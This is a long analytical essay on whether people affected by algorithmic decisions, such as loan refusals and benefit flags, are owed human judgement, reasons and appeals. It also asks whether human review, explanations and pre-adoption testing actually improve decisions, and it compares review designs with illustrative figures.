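A broad definition of human-centred AI works for a conference or a preamble, where somebody still has to fill in the details, but not for a contract. If a benefits agency invites bids for "a human-centred fraud detection system", a supplier can meet the requirement by testing its screens on a dozen caseworkers. The supplier would have to change its product to win if the agency instead asked for a system that gives every claimant the reasons for a flag and supports a decision on any appeal within two days.

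## Whether people are owed human judgement, reasons and a hearing

A benefits agency may ask its software supplier to provide for reasons and appeals simply to reduce mistakes. Many people think the agency owes claimants these things even if they don't make its decisions more accurate. Suppose the bank in the loan case had a model that made fewer errors than any loan officer, and that officers could not improve on. An applicant who was refused a loan might still object that nobody had considered their case, explained the refusal, or listened to them. An argument that supports one of these complaints may not support the others.

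### The argument from respect

One way to defend the complaints is to say that the bank has failed to respect the applicant as a person. In steps, the argument is:

1. Anyone who makes a decision that seriously affects a person must justify it to them.
2. Justifying a decision to someone means giving them reasons they can understand and answer.
3. Only someone who can respond to reasons can do this.
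4. Only people can respond to reasons.
5. So a person must either make the decision or hear the challenge to it.

People usually leave out the fourth step, because until recently nobody had much reason to doubt it.

The first step is false as a general rule. Someone who ends a marriage may affect their spouse far more than a bank could, but they don't owe the spouse reasons that would survive an appeal. Public bodies don't always give reasons either. Law professor Aziz Huq points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the US Supreme Court typically gives none when it declines to hear a case. The step is more plausible for institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as a benefits agency. These probably include lenders as a group, if people need credit to get a home or an education, but it is less clear that they include one bank among twenty.

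### Reasons people can use

In *The right to explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that such institutions owe people reasons. The paper starts with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't follow them or show that he has followed them. Vredenburgh says he lacks "informed self-advocacy", the abilities people need to act for themselves within an institution. These are the abilities to argue about what its rules should be, plan their lives around those rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected.

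On this account, a demand amounts to a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a standing threat, nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and the burden of meeting it is tolerable. The threat here is opacity, which can come from a bureaucracy as easily as from an algorithm.

Even if people need evidence of unfair treatment more than they need explanations, they may need an explanation to recognise that evidence. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests. Every employer turned him down, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and would need to hear what the employer thought the test measured,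 and why that mattered for the job, before they could tell whether "red" was worth complaining about.

A harder problem is giving explanations that are both useful and affordable. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a full one may be too complicated to use, and one tailored to each person may be too expensive. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should explain their general rules and the reasons for them, and that people should have free expert help. Claimants in Indiana's automated welfare system lacked such help. They got notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing.

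Being told the general rules would help the applicant whose missed payment followed a hospital stay, because a bank that had to defend counting missed payments might also have to say whether illness makes a difference. It would help the applicant with the wrong income much less. "We count income and missed payments, and we require a 50% chance of repayment" accurately states the rules but leaves out the €2,100 figure. However, Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where people depend heavily on credit, and an expert provided free of charge might think to ask for the file.

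Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to most kinds of explanation for most decisions. One reason to take this seriously is that Vredenburgh defends explanations only as a means for people to advocate for themselves. They would need to do this much less if an agency had fair, simple rules and reliably corrected its own mistakes. Vredenburgh partly agrees, and thinks it is sometimes better to give people more ways to get something they need than better advice about the only way. But claimants can't tell from outside whether an agency corrects its own mistakes, so they have good grounds to want reasons until the agency can prove that it does.

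This defence doesn't require a person to make the decision. Vredenburgh would even let AI systems serve as the free experts in some lower-stakes cases, which would reserve human staff for people appealing a decision. The appeal is essential because knowing why an agency refused a benefit doesn't overturn the refusal.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Loan officers can't always give their real reasons either. An officer who refuses someone on a hunch may later say that the income was too low, and sincerely believe it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making is similarly opaque, and they worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. In three experiments reported by Bonezzi (2022), participants demanded less transparency from human deciders than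 from algorithms, which suggests that people do apply different standards.

People justify what they did by talking about their beliefs and aims, not their brain cells, and Zerilli and colleagues want the same kind of account from algorithms. It might be enough for a bank to say "The recorded income is too low for a loan of this size", without describing the model's inner workings. The double-standard charge therefore counts against demanding a complete account of the model, but not against demanding usable reasons.

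Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that equal transparency isn't enough, because what remains hidden is different. People's hidden processes are much the same from one person to the next, and we have had a long time to learn how they go wrong. AI systems differ with their data and instructions, and they change quickly. A bank knows roughly what prejudice in a loan officer looks like, but a model might disadvantage the same group through a combination of facts that nobody would think to check.

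This reply is good for a newly installed model but weakens as the bank tests it. The bank can run a million files through the model, or change one detail in a file and run it again, which it can't do with an officer's mind. Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if an AI's hidden processes became as predictable as ours.

A simpler reply is that if officers often give reasons that aren't their real ones, applicants may have a complaint against officers too, and people and machines can be held to the same standard without choosing the lower one.

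### Whether only a person can listen

A conventional credit model can't respond to an applicant who explains that a hospital stay caused a missed payment, but a current language model can read the explanation, prompt the applicant for the dates of the stay, compare them with the payment record and change its recommendation. Philosophers disagree about whether this is understanding. But if responding to a reason only means changing the decision when the reason is good, software can sometimes do it, and the fourth step of the argument fails.

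Solove and Matsumi (2024) think something would still be missing, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready for and may never be. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give the example of a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks and discovers problems at home, such as having to care for siblings. The teacher can extend deadlines or arrange tutoring. Rigidly applying the same standard to every student would penalise this one unfairly.

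The example mostly shows the value of asking. A system that asked every struggling student about their life at home might help more of them than a teacher with 150 students and no spare time. Anyone defending the fourth step has to argue that the student deserves a listener who knows what it is like to be tired or ashamed, regardless of the outcome of the conversation.

Many people feel strongly that respect requires a human decision-maker, but Huq doubts that this feeling can support a right. A hurried official who looks down on claimants may be more humiliating than a machine, and some people find it easier to confide in software because they don't feel judged. An applicant who is embarrassed about an old debt might well prefer the software. If so, respect seems to require that people can ask for a human listener, which is a weaker requirement than a human deciding every case.

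Respect may also require care about exceptions. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes assessing decision rules by three factors: individualization, uncertainty and harm. The applicant with the hospital stay would have a strong claim on all three. The model doesn't account for what is unusual about them, its estimate is close to the threshold, and a refusal could leave them without a car and then without a job. A bank could use these factors to choose which files a person should read properly, instead of having someone spend twenty seconds on each.

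### A well-calibrated machine in place of a person

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The system would have to be trained on sound data, perform well, and respect privacy, equality and due process. The proposal concerns governments, not banks.

One case in the article seems at first to support human review. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

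Huq replies that we should judge the whole system, because human review can add errors as well as remove them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay that defends the same right, gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against their children's deservedly low grades and persuade fallible reviewers to raise them. Appeals at the bank could add more errors than they removed if reviewers gave in too easily. The bank might help more people by spending the money on better data instead, which also benefits those who never appeal.

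This is a strong argument against relying on appeals alone. But calibration describes how a system performs over many cases, and our applicant's complaint is about one. Even a well-calibrated model can score a person on the wrong income. The applicant has a payslip that would show the correct figure, and it would be unfair to ignore it because other applicants might mislead a reviewer. This supports a hearing, though not necessarily a human one. Software that checked the payslip and reran the model would be enough.

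The hospital stay is different because somebody has to decide whether illness should excuse a missed payment, and that is partly a moral question. Huq argues that where the law fixes in advance which facts count, an appeal based on some other fact is pointless. But Huq also thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with a moral element, so even on Huq's view a person should decide whether illness counts, either once, when writing the rule, or separately in each case.

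### Public power and accountable officials

When an agency stops someone's benefits, it uses power that belongs to the public. According to the argument from legitimacy, only officials who answer to the public may use that power. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must also be able to know about governing power and challenge it if need be, which opaque systems may make impossible. *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a notice from the research group MINT, summarises his view. A private bank doesn't govern anyone in this sense, so these arguments apply to it only by analogy.

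Neither condition obviously requires an official in every case. A tax authority can calculate a million bills by computer without anyone reading them. Officials chose the method, legislators can question them about it, and a court can set aside an unlawful bill. Huq similarly argues that people supply reasons earlier, when they design the system. An accountable institution seems to be enough if its rules are settled and public, somebody has the power to change them, and each taxpayer can dispute their own bill.

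When the law calls for judgement, it is not enough that an accountable official chose the rule. Suppose a legislature could have set an income cutoff for cancelling debts, but chose instead to let an agency cancel a debt if repayment would be "unreasonable". If the agency then programs a fixed cutoff, an accountable official has chosen the cutoff, but nobody has considered whether repayment would be unreasonable for the particular claimant.

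Accountability can also come too late. Australia's ministers answered to parliament throughout the Robodebt scheme, yet hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful debt claims. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, therefore proposes moving the main safeguard earlier. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that any planned human oversight works, before the public decided whether to allow the algorithm.

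Requiring human deciders also slows a government down. An agency that needs 500 officials to send debt notices depends on their willingness to do so, and some may object. Huq accepts that a human role can slow the state, but says that whether this is desirable depends on what the state is doing. Slowing drone strikes, one of Huq's examples, may save lives, while slowing benefit payments leaves people waiting for money.

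### Someone to answer for the harm

An AI system has no legal personality, and it can't pay compensation or be deterred by punishment. Corrêa and colleagues describe this as one reason for human oversight, since appointing a person to oversee the system makes it easier to hold someone liable. But a bank that uses AI to assess loans does have legal personality, and far more money than its loan officers. If the aim is compensation and deterrence, the applicant should be able to sue the bank whether or not an officer read the file. The case for a named person has to rest on something a company can't easily provide, such as an individual who can admit the mistake and has a personal stake in not repeating it.

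Naming someone can also misplace the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but some of the blame belongs to the design of a system that handed them control at a very difficult moment.

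Our loan officer could easily end up in the same position. If a newspaper reported the refusal, the bank could truthfully say that a trained officer had decided the case, without mentioning that the officer had twenty seconds and no way to request a payslip. To avoid this, the bank should assign responsibility according to who could have prevented each mistake:

- Whoever runs the income feed answers for wrong figures that routine checks would have caught.
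- The credit committee answers for the threshold.
- The manager who set the pace answers for errors that nobody could find in twenty seconds.
- The officer answers for ignoring a payslip that was on the screen.

An officer who had the time and power to get the decision right shouldn't be able to blame the computer. The bank should also name a senior person to answer for the system as a whole, with the power to change it or switch it off. Putting an officer's name on every refusal adds no accountability unless the officer could in practice have decided otherwise.

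### What decision subjects consider fair

Most research on perceived fairness has compared human deciders with fully automated ones, and people usually consider the humans fairer. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines whether adding a person to an AI system makes it seem fairer, which is a more useful question for the loan case. In its experiment, 223 people read about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI decided whether a property owner would get a warning letter. In the other, the AI flagged properties and a civil servant made the final decision.

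Participants rated the process about 1.25 points fairer, on a seven-point scale, when the civil servant decided. They also rated that arrangement higher for ability, benevolence and integrity. Even so, both arrangements averaged below the midpoint for benevolence, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 with the AI alone, on a scale from −3 to 3.

Participants' ratings of the decider's ability and integrity predicted how fair they thought the process was, but ratings of benevolence didn't significantly predict it after controlling for the other two. This counts slightly against the view that people want a human decider mainly for sympathy. Participants seem to have cared more about whether the decider was competent and principled, although ratings from a single questionnaire can't establish causation.

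Earlier studies comparing AI with and without a person mostly found no clear difference. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this may be because the person in those studies mainly supervised the AI, whereas the civil servant in their own study made the final decision. If they are right, applicants may not view a bank much more favourably for having someone who only monitors its model.

Ratings like these can't establish what a city owes its residents. The participants judged a written description of someone else's case, so they would have given a civil servant who approved every flag in five seconds the same rating as a careful one. People who agreed with the city's rental policy also rated the decision-maker's integrity slightly higher, although a popular policy can still be enforced dishonestly.

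People may also prefer a process that serves them worse. Huq recalls that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to relying on human judgement and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Perceptions are still useful as evidence. If refused applicants keep telling the bank that nobody listened to them, it should check whether anybody did.

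### What each argument supports

| Argument | What it supports | Whether a person has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | A hearing, with reasons beforehand | Probably, if the decision subject asks for a person |
| Informed self-advocacy | Reasons, which need an appeals process to be of use | Not always |
| The decision subject knows something the institution doesn't | Only a hearing | Not to check a payslip, but yes if no rule covers the new fact |
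| Publicity of governing power | Only reasons, given for the system as a whole | No, though officials must answer for them |
| Legitimacy, where the law calls for judgement | A human decider | Yes |
| Responsibility | Someone who answers for the system | Yes, but not in each case |

The case for a human decider is narrower than the case for reasons or a hearing. It is strong when the law leaves a matter to an official's judgement, or when the decision depends on a moral question that no rule has settled. Decisions about ordinary consumer loans rarely meet either condition.

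On these arguments, the bank owes the applicant with the wrong income a letter that states the figure and explains how to submit a payslip. It owes the applicant with the hospital stay either a rule about illness that somebody has thought through or a person who can make an exception. It doesn't owe either of them an officer who reads the file before the first refusal, so the case for employing one has to be that the officer improves the bank's decisions.

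## Whether these requirements improve decisions

The case for having a loan officer check the model's recommendations, if it rests on better decisions, has four premises:

1. AI systems make errors that people can recognise.
2. Reviewers who have authority and explanations will correct those errors.
3. Appeals will catch the rest.
4. The gains exceed the costs.

If all four are true, the bank should want officers, explanations and appeals even if it owes nobody any of them.

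### The evidence for each premise

People can recognise some errors. Green cites an evaluation of a tool that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. This evidence is encouraging because it comes from real cases. However, recognising an error depends on what the reviewer can compare the output with. Our loan officer could spot the wrong income by checking a payslip, but no document would show that a refused applicant would have repaid.

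Less evidence supports the idea that reviewers with authority will use it well. Green reports that US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since a judge may know something the score leaves out. However, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes a study which found that following the algorithm would have considerably lowered incarceration rates without reducing public safety.

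Explanations may not close the gap. In an online experiment by Walter and two colleagues, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Noticing that advice is bad and knowing the right answer are separate skills. A loan officer might learn that the model undervalues irregular income without knowing by how much. Feedback on past decisions improved both skills in the experiment, but it is hard to provide in lending, where a default can take years to occur.

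Appeals can't catch all the remaining errors, because people who wrongly receive a loan have no reason to appeal. Green adds that a right to request review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, and that many lack the means or knowledge to use it. Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed fewer than 12% of refusals. Appeals are much better suited to errors that the applicant knows about and can prove.

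The hardest of the four questions to answer is whether the gains exceed the costs. The experiments on reviewers measure accuracy but mostly omit the cost of review, and the EU's cost estimates don't include how many wrong decisions the spending would prevent.

### Green's two flaws

Green's article surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and the most demanding require meaningful human input. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so the criticism doesn't apply to a public task force that reviews a whole system.

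Green finds two flaws in these policies. They assume abilities that people mostly lack, and they then lend legitimacy to bad tools. When critics say a tool is inaccurate, the agency answers that a person makes the final decision. The criticism loses its force, and the agency adopts the tool. When the tool causes harm, the agency blames the person.

Detroit police, for example, arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed the investigation and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have been more careful, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to deploy such a system.

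Green also criticises *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, and that it then needs to be good enough to do so. This objection to the court's reasoning is convincing, but it doesn't show that a score can never "inform" a decision without determining it, because a score could properly change some sentences and not others.

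The claim about people's abilities is a little too strong. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and criminal justice, and the clinicians who rejected about two-thirds of an AI's wrong knee diagnoses are a clear counterexample. The evidence does support the weaker claim that nobody should assume a reviewer will be effective. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because we don't know whether Detroit would have gone without facial recognition if nobody had promised human review. Green describes telling cases but doesn't compare places with and without such policies.

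The second flaw would remain even if reviewers were perfect. Someone who objects to police surveillance as such will still object to it if officers catch every false match. Green argues that effective review would make the surveillance harder to oppose. People who think the surveillance is justified will count this effect as a success, so this part of the argument depends on a judgement about the tool's purpose.

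### Proof before adoption

Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the government agency, which must publish a report justifying a tool and get approval from the public or an elected body before adopting it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, and its city council decides whether a department may use it.

The report must first establish that the use doesn't cross a red line, such as a violation of fundamental rights. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, given the stakes:

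| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only people, using the tool as far as research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people, using the tool as far as research shows a benefit |

This grid would split a bank's loan decision into two parts. Estimating repayment from an accurate file needs little discretion, but deciding whether illness should excuse a missed payment needs a lot.

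The agency must test people working with the tool, not just the tool alone. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the tool. The agency may adopt the tool only if the results suggest that it improves people's decisions and that they can oversee it as expected. The agency must also keep monitoring them after adoption.

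Walter says Green suggests abandoning human oversight, but Green explicitly rejects simply removing it and letting algorithms run alone. Green objects to using a human reviewer to justify a doubtful tool. This makes the requirement stricter for anyone who relies on a reviewer, because they have to show that the reviewer helps. The requirement becomes weaker in one corner of the grid, where Green warns that too much human involvement could make a trustworthy tool's decisions worse. Someone who believes that every refusal needs a human decider would reasonably call that a rejection of human oversight.

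The proposals for testing also differ over whether a failed test should restrict the human review or keep the tool out of use. Walter wants mandatory tests that compare outcomes under human oversight with what they would have been without intervention. If the reviewer doesn't help, Walter argues, the law should limit or prohibit the review, which could leave the tool running alone. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised trials and says that a system should not go into use in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases.

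A bank has to measure the results of people alone, the tool alone, and the two together to choose between them. In the experiments on fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI alone did best, followed by people using the AI, and then people alone.

Such tests can be large. A bank would need about 10,800 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.5% at the usual significance level. It would also have to check the facts in those files, including the files for refused applications. A small lender would struggle to do this alone, but its software supplier might run one test across several banks.

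Another objection is that the burden of proof falls only on the new tool. If an agency's staff already make biased decisions, they can keep making them for years while the agency gathers evidence about the tool. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform in other ways. That is true, but a fair test should measure the existing staff as strictly as the tool.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

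*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to an argument by the philosopher Alex John London. Less accurate models miss more disease, so London argues that without assurance of some benefit that makes up for this, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". He points out that doctors often don't know why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also misled them. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed otherwise. A trial can establish that something works without establishing why.

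Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnosis doesn't guarantee a healthier patient, because doctors may ignore advice they don't understand. In an invented example, an opaque model detects 95% of cases and doctors act on 80% of its correct alerts, while a readable model detects 90% and doctors act on 95% of its correct alerts. Doctors then treat 76% of cases with the opaque model and 85.5% with the readable one. The example shows only that a less accurate model could do more good. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Rudin's argument that readable models often lose no accuracy.

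London can accept much of this reply, since he also wants trials in clinical practice that measure patient outcomes. An opaque model will do badly in such a trial if doctors ignore its alerts. So the two sides disagree mainly about which model to prefer before anyone has run the trial.

A well-known model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. London responds that hospitals should use a model only for the exact decision on which they have tested it. This is sound advice, but being able to read the model helps people notice the problem before a patient is at risk.

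Other writers take intermediate positions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. In a 2025 review of the arguments, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

London's argument is about mechanisms, which the applicant doesn't need to understand. They need to know that the bank recorded their income as €2,100, much as a patient needs to know that their chart lists the wrong allergy. The bank could accept London's argument, use the most accurate model available, and still state the recorded income in its letter to the applicant.

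### Expense and delay

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), published with the proposed AI Act, estimated the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or at most 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Checks on compliance would add another 2–5%. A table in the Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists costs per application of €6,000–7,000 once, €5,000–8,000 on a recurring basis, and €3,000–7,500 for verification.

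The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated a cost of €10.9 billion a year by 2025, more than 20 times the top of the Commission's range. Part of the difference comes from how the think tank used an estimate from a study for the Commission. According to DataGuidance, the study estimated that bringing an average AI product into compliance would cost about €30,000 a year, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. CEPS (2021), whose researchers worked on the study, objects that the think tank seems to have applied the 17%, an upper bound, to all AI spending. Most AI systems would not be high-risk, and companies would do some of the work anyway.

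The Commission's own estimate may be too low. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, note that the estimate left out some kinds of cost that the study had included. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports a dispute over whether to count the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. The think tank's analyst counted it, while Commission staff said that most AI companies already had such a system.

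All these figures are forecasts from 2021 for a whole package of duties, and they are of little use for estimating the cost of a loan officer's review. If an officer costs €40 an hour and takes five minutes per file, €8,000 pays for the review of 2,400 files. A bank with 100,000 applications a year would need about €333,000 to have them all read. If review prevented a net 500 wrong decisions, the bank would spend about €667 on each, which may be worth it for a mortgage but probably not for a €1,000 loan. The bank could avoid delaying every applicant by approving clear cases at once and having officers read only the proposed refusals.

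Some of the expense comes from unclear rules. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules gave companies more time without fixing the Act's design. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply are unfinished and are meant to cover fields as different as health care and policing. Qualified assessment bodies are scarce. Raposo thinks this uncertainty favours companies with plenty of lawyers and money, and doubts that it protects anyone's rights.

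Raposo gives no cost figures and doesn't discuss human oversight, but *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief that draws on 15 interviews, names the human oversight provisions as a recurring concern. Delay also puts decision subjects at risk because, as AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* points out, organisations can use potentially harmful systems for longer without the full safeguards. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns that a weaker duty to train staff in AI may leave them without the skill or confidence to challenge AI output.

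These complaints are compatible, because a vague duty to provide "effective" oversight can be both expensive for the bank and useless to the applicant. If banks instead had to measure how often officers catch planted errors and how often they overturn correct recommendations, they could plan for the duty more easily, and it would be much harder to comply by just putting a banner on a screen.

### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

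A bank may fear that applicants will use explanations to cheat. It can catch false claims about income by checking payslips. It is harder to deal with applicants who raise their score without becoming more likely to repay, for example by briefly moving borrowed money into a savings account. If enough people do this, savings stop predicting repayment. The bank can instead use the average balance over several months, or remove savings from the score.

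Fraud detection needs more secrecy, because a detailed list of warning signs helps fraudsters avoid them. But the agency can tell a claimant which fact it doubts. An honest claimant can respond to a statement such as "Our records show that you had a job in March", which doesn't reveal how the system chose the case.

Human review can intrude on privacy in a way that a model doesn't. A payslip shows an officer where the applicant works, and an applicant who wants the bank to excuse a missed payment may have to disclose an illness. The bank can limit the intrusion by asking only for what it needs, such as a hospital letter that gives the dates of the stay but no diagnosis. It could also let only the reviewer see the letter and delete it after the case closes. The applicant should also be free to leave the illness out, though the bank then can't take it into account.

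Telling applicants their own recorded income reveals almost nothing about the model, so it poses little risk to trade secrets. Unlimited "what-if" queries would reveal more. By halving the range each time, an applicant could find an income cutoff between €0 and €10,000, to the nearest €100, in about seven queries. A limit of three would prevent one applicant from doing this, although several could pool their results. Regulators and auditors can inspect the rest of the model in confidence, as the EU court's ruling on credit scores allows.

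Green asks for more than this from governments, including access to the source code and training data. If a supplier refuses, an agency can buy from someone else or do without the tool. A private bank has a better case for keeping its formula secret, but not for hiding applicants' own data from them.

### When the AI is better than its reviewers

Agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, and that training can't fully solve this problem. As AI outperforms people on more tasks, an officer's unaided opinion about a case becomes a worse reason to overrule the tool.

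This matters less where someone can check the answer. An officer who estimates repayment much less accurately than the model can still see that €2,100 and €2,600 don't match. Software can, and probably should, make that comparison too. People are then more useful for deciding what to check and investigating records that don't match.

A bank can only partly check a model's predictions of repayment, because it learns the outcomes months or years later and only for the loans it makes. A model that was accurate in a strong economy may fail in a recession before the repayment data show it. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give past accuracy when conditions have changed.

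It isn't clear what it would mean for a system to outperform a person on open-ended questions, such as whether illness should excuse a missed payment. A system might write a more persuasive argument than any officer could, but that makes things worse if the policy it argues for is wrong. Reviewers can use the system to find objections and similar cases, but someone with the authority to set the policy still has to choose it and defend the choice.

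Apart from their accuracy on ordinary files, skilled people are worth keeping because they may have to take over when the model fails. Green cites research showing that automating part of a job can make the remaining part harder and cause people's skills to deteriorate. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The Parliament Magazine's article says that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the crash, which was too late for even a skilled operator to help. A loan officer would have more time to take over, but might have lost some skill after three years without assessing a file unaided.

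The value of this reserve is roughly the chance that the bank will need it multiplied by the loss it would prevent. If there is a 2% chance each year of a failure in which skilled officers would save the bank €10 million, they are worth €200,000 a year as insurance. But this doesn't justify having them approve every recommendation, since that may be how they lose the skill. The bank could instead have each officer decide a few files a week without seeing the model's estimate. That would keep them in practice and show how well people do alone.

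### Four designs for the loan decision

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications and its system decides 400 of them wrongly, judged by the bank's own threshold and the applicants' true facts. Half of the errors are wrongful refusals. The 2,000 uncertain files, with estimates between 0.40 and 0.60, contain 240 of the errors, and the 8,000 clear files contain the other 160. In the files they review, officers correct half of the errors and wrongly reverse 2% of the correct decisions.

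If people come in only on appeal, 40 of the 200 wrongly refused applicants appeal and 32 win. Another 190 people appeal against correct refusals, and about 10 of them win. If the bank relies on audits, someone thoroughly checks 500 random files and reopens the cases that were wrong. All these numbers are invented, but they make the trade-offs easier to see:

| Design | Files a person reads | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net gain |
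|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every file | 10,000 | 200 | 192 | 8 |
| Review of uncertain files | 2,000 | 120 | 35 | 85 |
| People only on appeal | 230 | 32 | About 10 | About 22 |
| Full automation with audits | 500 | About 20 | 0 | About 20, plus future errors prevented |

**Review of every file** works best when officers rarely overturn correct decisions. On the clear files here, officers fix 80 errors but wrongly overturn 157 correct decisions, so the bank would do better not to review those files. Reviewing them becomes worthwhile if officers wrongly overturn fewer than about 1% of correct decisions. At 0.5%, reviewing every file gains 152 correct decisions, compared with 111 for reviewing only the uncertain files. This design also suits decisions that are few and serious, and those where officers have information the system lacks. Our applicant, for example, benefits only if the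 officer sees a payslip.

**Review of uncertain files** works well if the system's errors occur mostly when its estimates are close to the threshold. At 0.46, our applicant's file would get a careful reading. But the system doesn't detect that an income record is wrong, so an applicant whose estimate fell from 0.75 to 0.35 because of a similar mistake would get no review. Errors near the threshold also cost the bank relatively little by its own calculation, so it may be tempted to spend too little time on them, even though the applicant loses the loan.

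**Having people review only appeals** adds about one correct decision for every ten files read, compared with one in 24 when they review the uncertain files. It works best when applicants know what is on file, can prove that it is wrong, and are able to wait. It is also the design most likely to reveal the hospital stay, because the applicant can mention it. However, it leaves all 200 wrongful approvals in place, along with the refusals of 160 people who never appeal.

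**Full automation with audits** works best when someone can check the answers and many errors have the same cause. If a faulty payroll feed caused 100 of the 400 errors, the sample would contain about five of them and would have a better than 99% chance of containing at least one. Repairing the feed would then prevent about 100 errors in the next 10,000 applications. But our applicant has only a 5% chance of being in the sample, so their case would probably go unchecked unless the bank traced everyone the feed affected. An EU lender also couldn't rely on this design alone for consumer loans, because applicants have a right to human intervention.

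The bank can combine these designs. If it reviewed the uncertain files, heard the appeals and audited 500 files, it would read at most about 2,730 files, a little over a quarter of the total.
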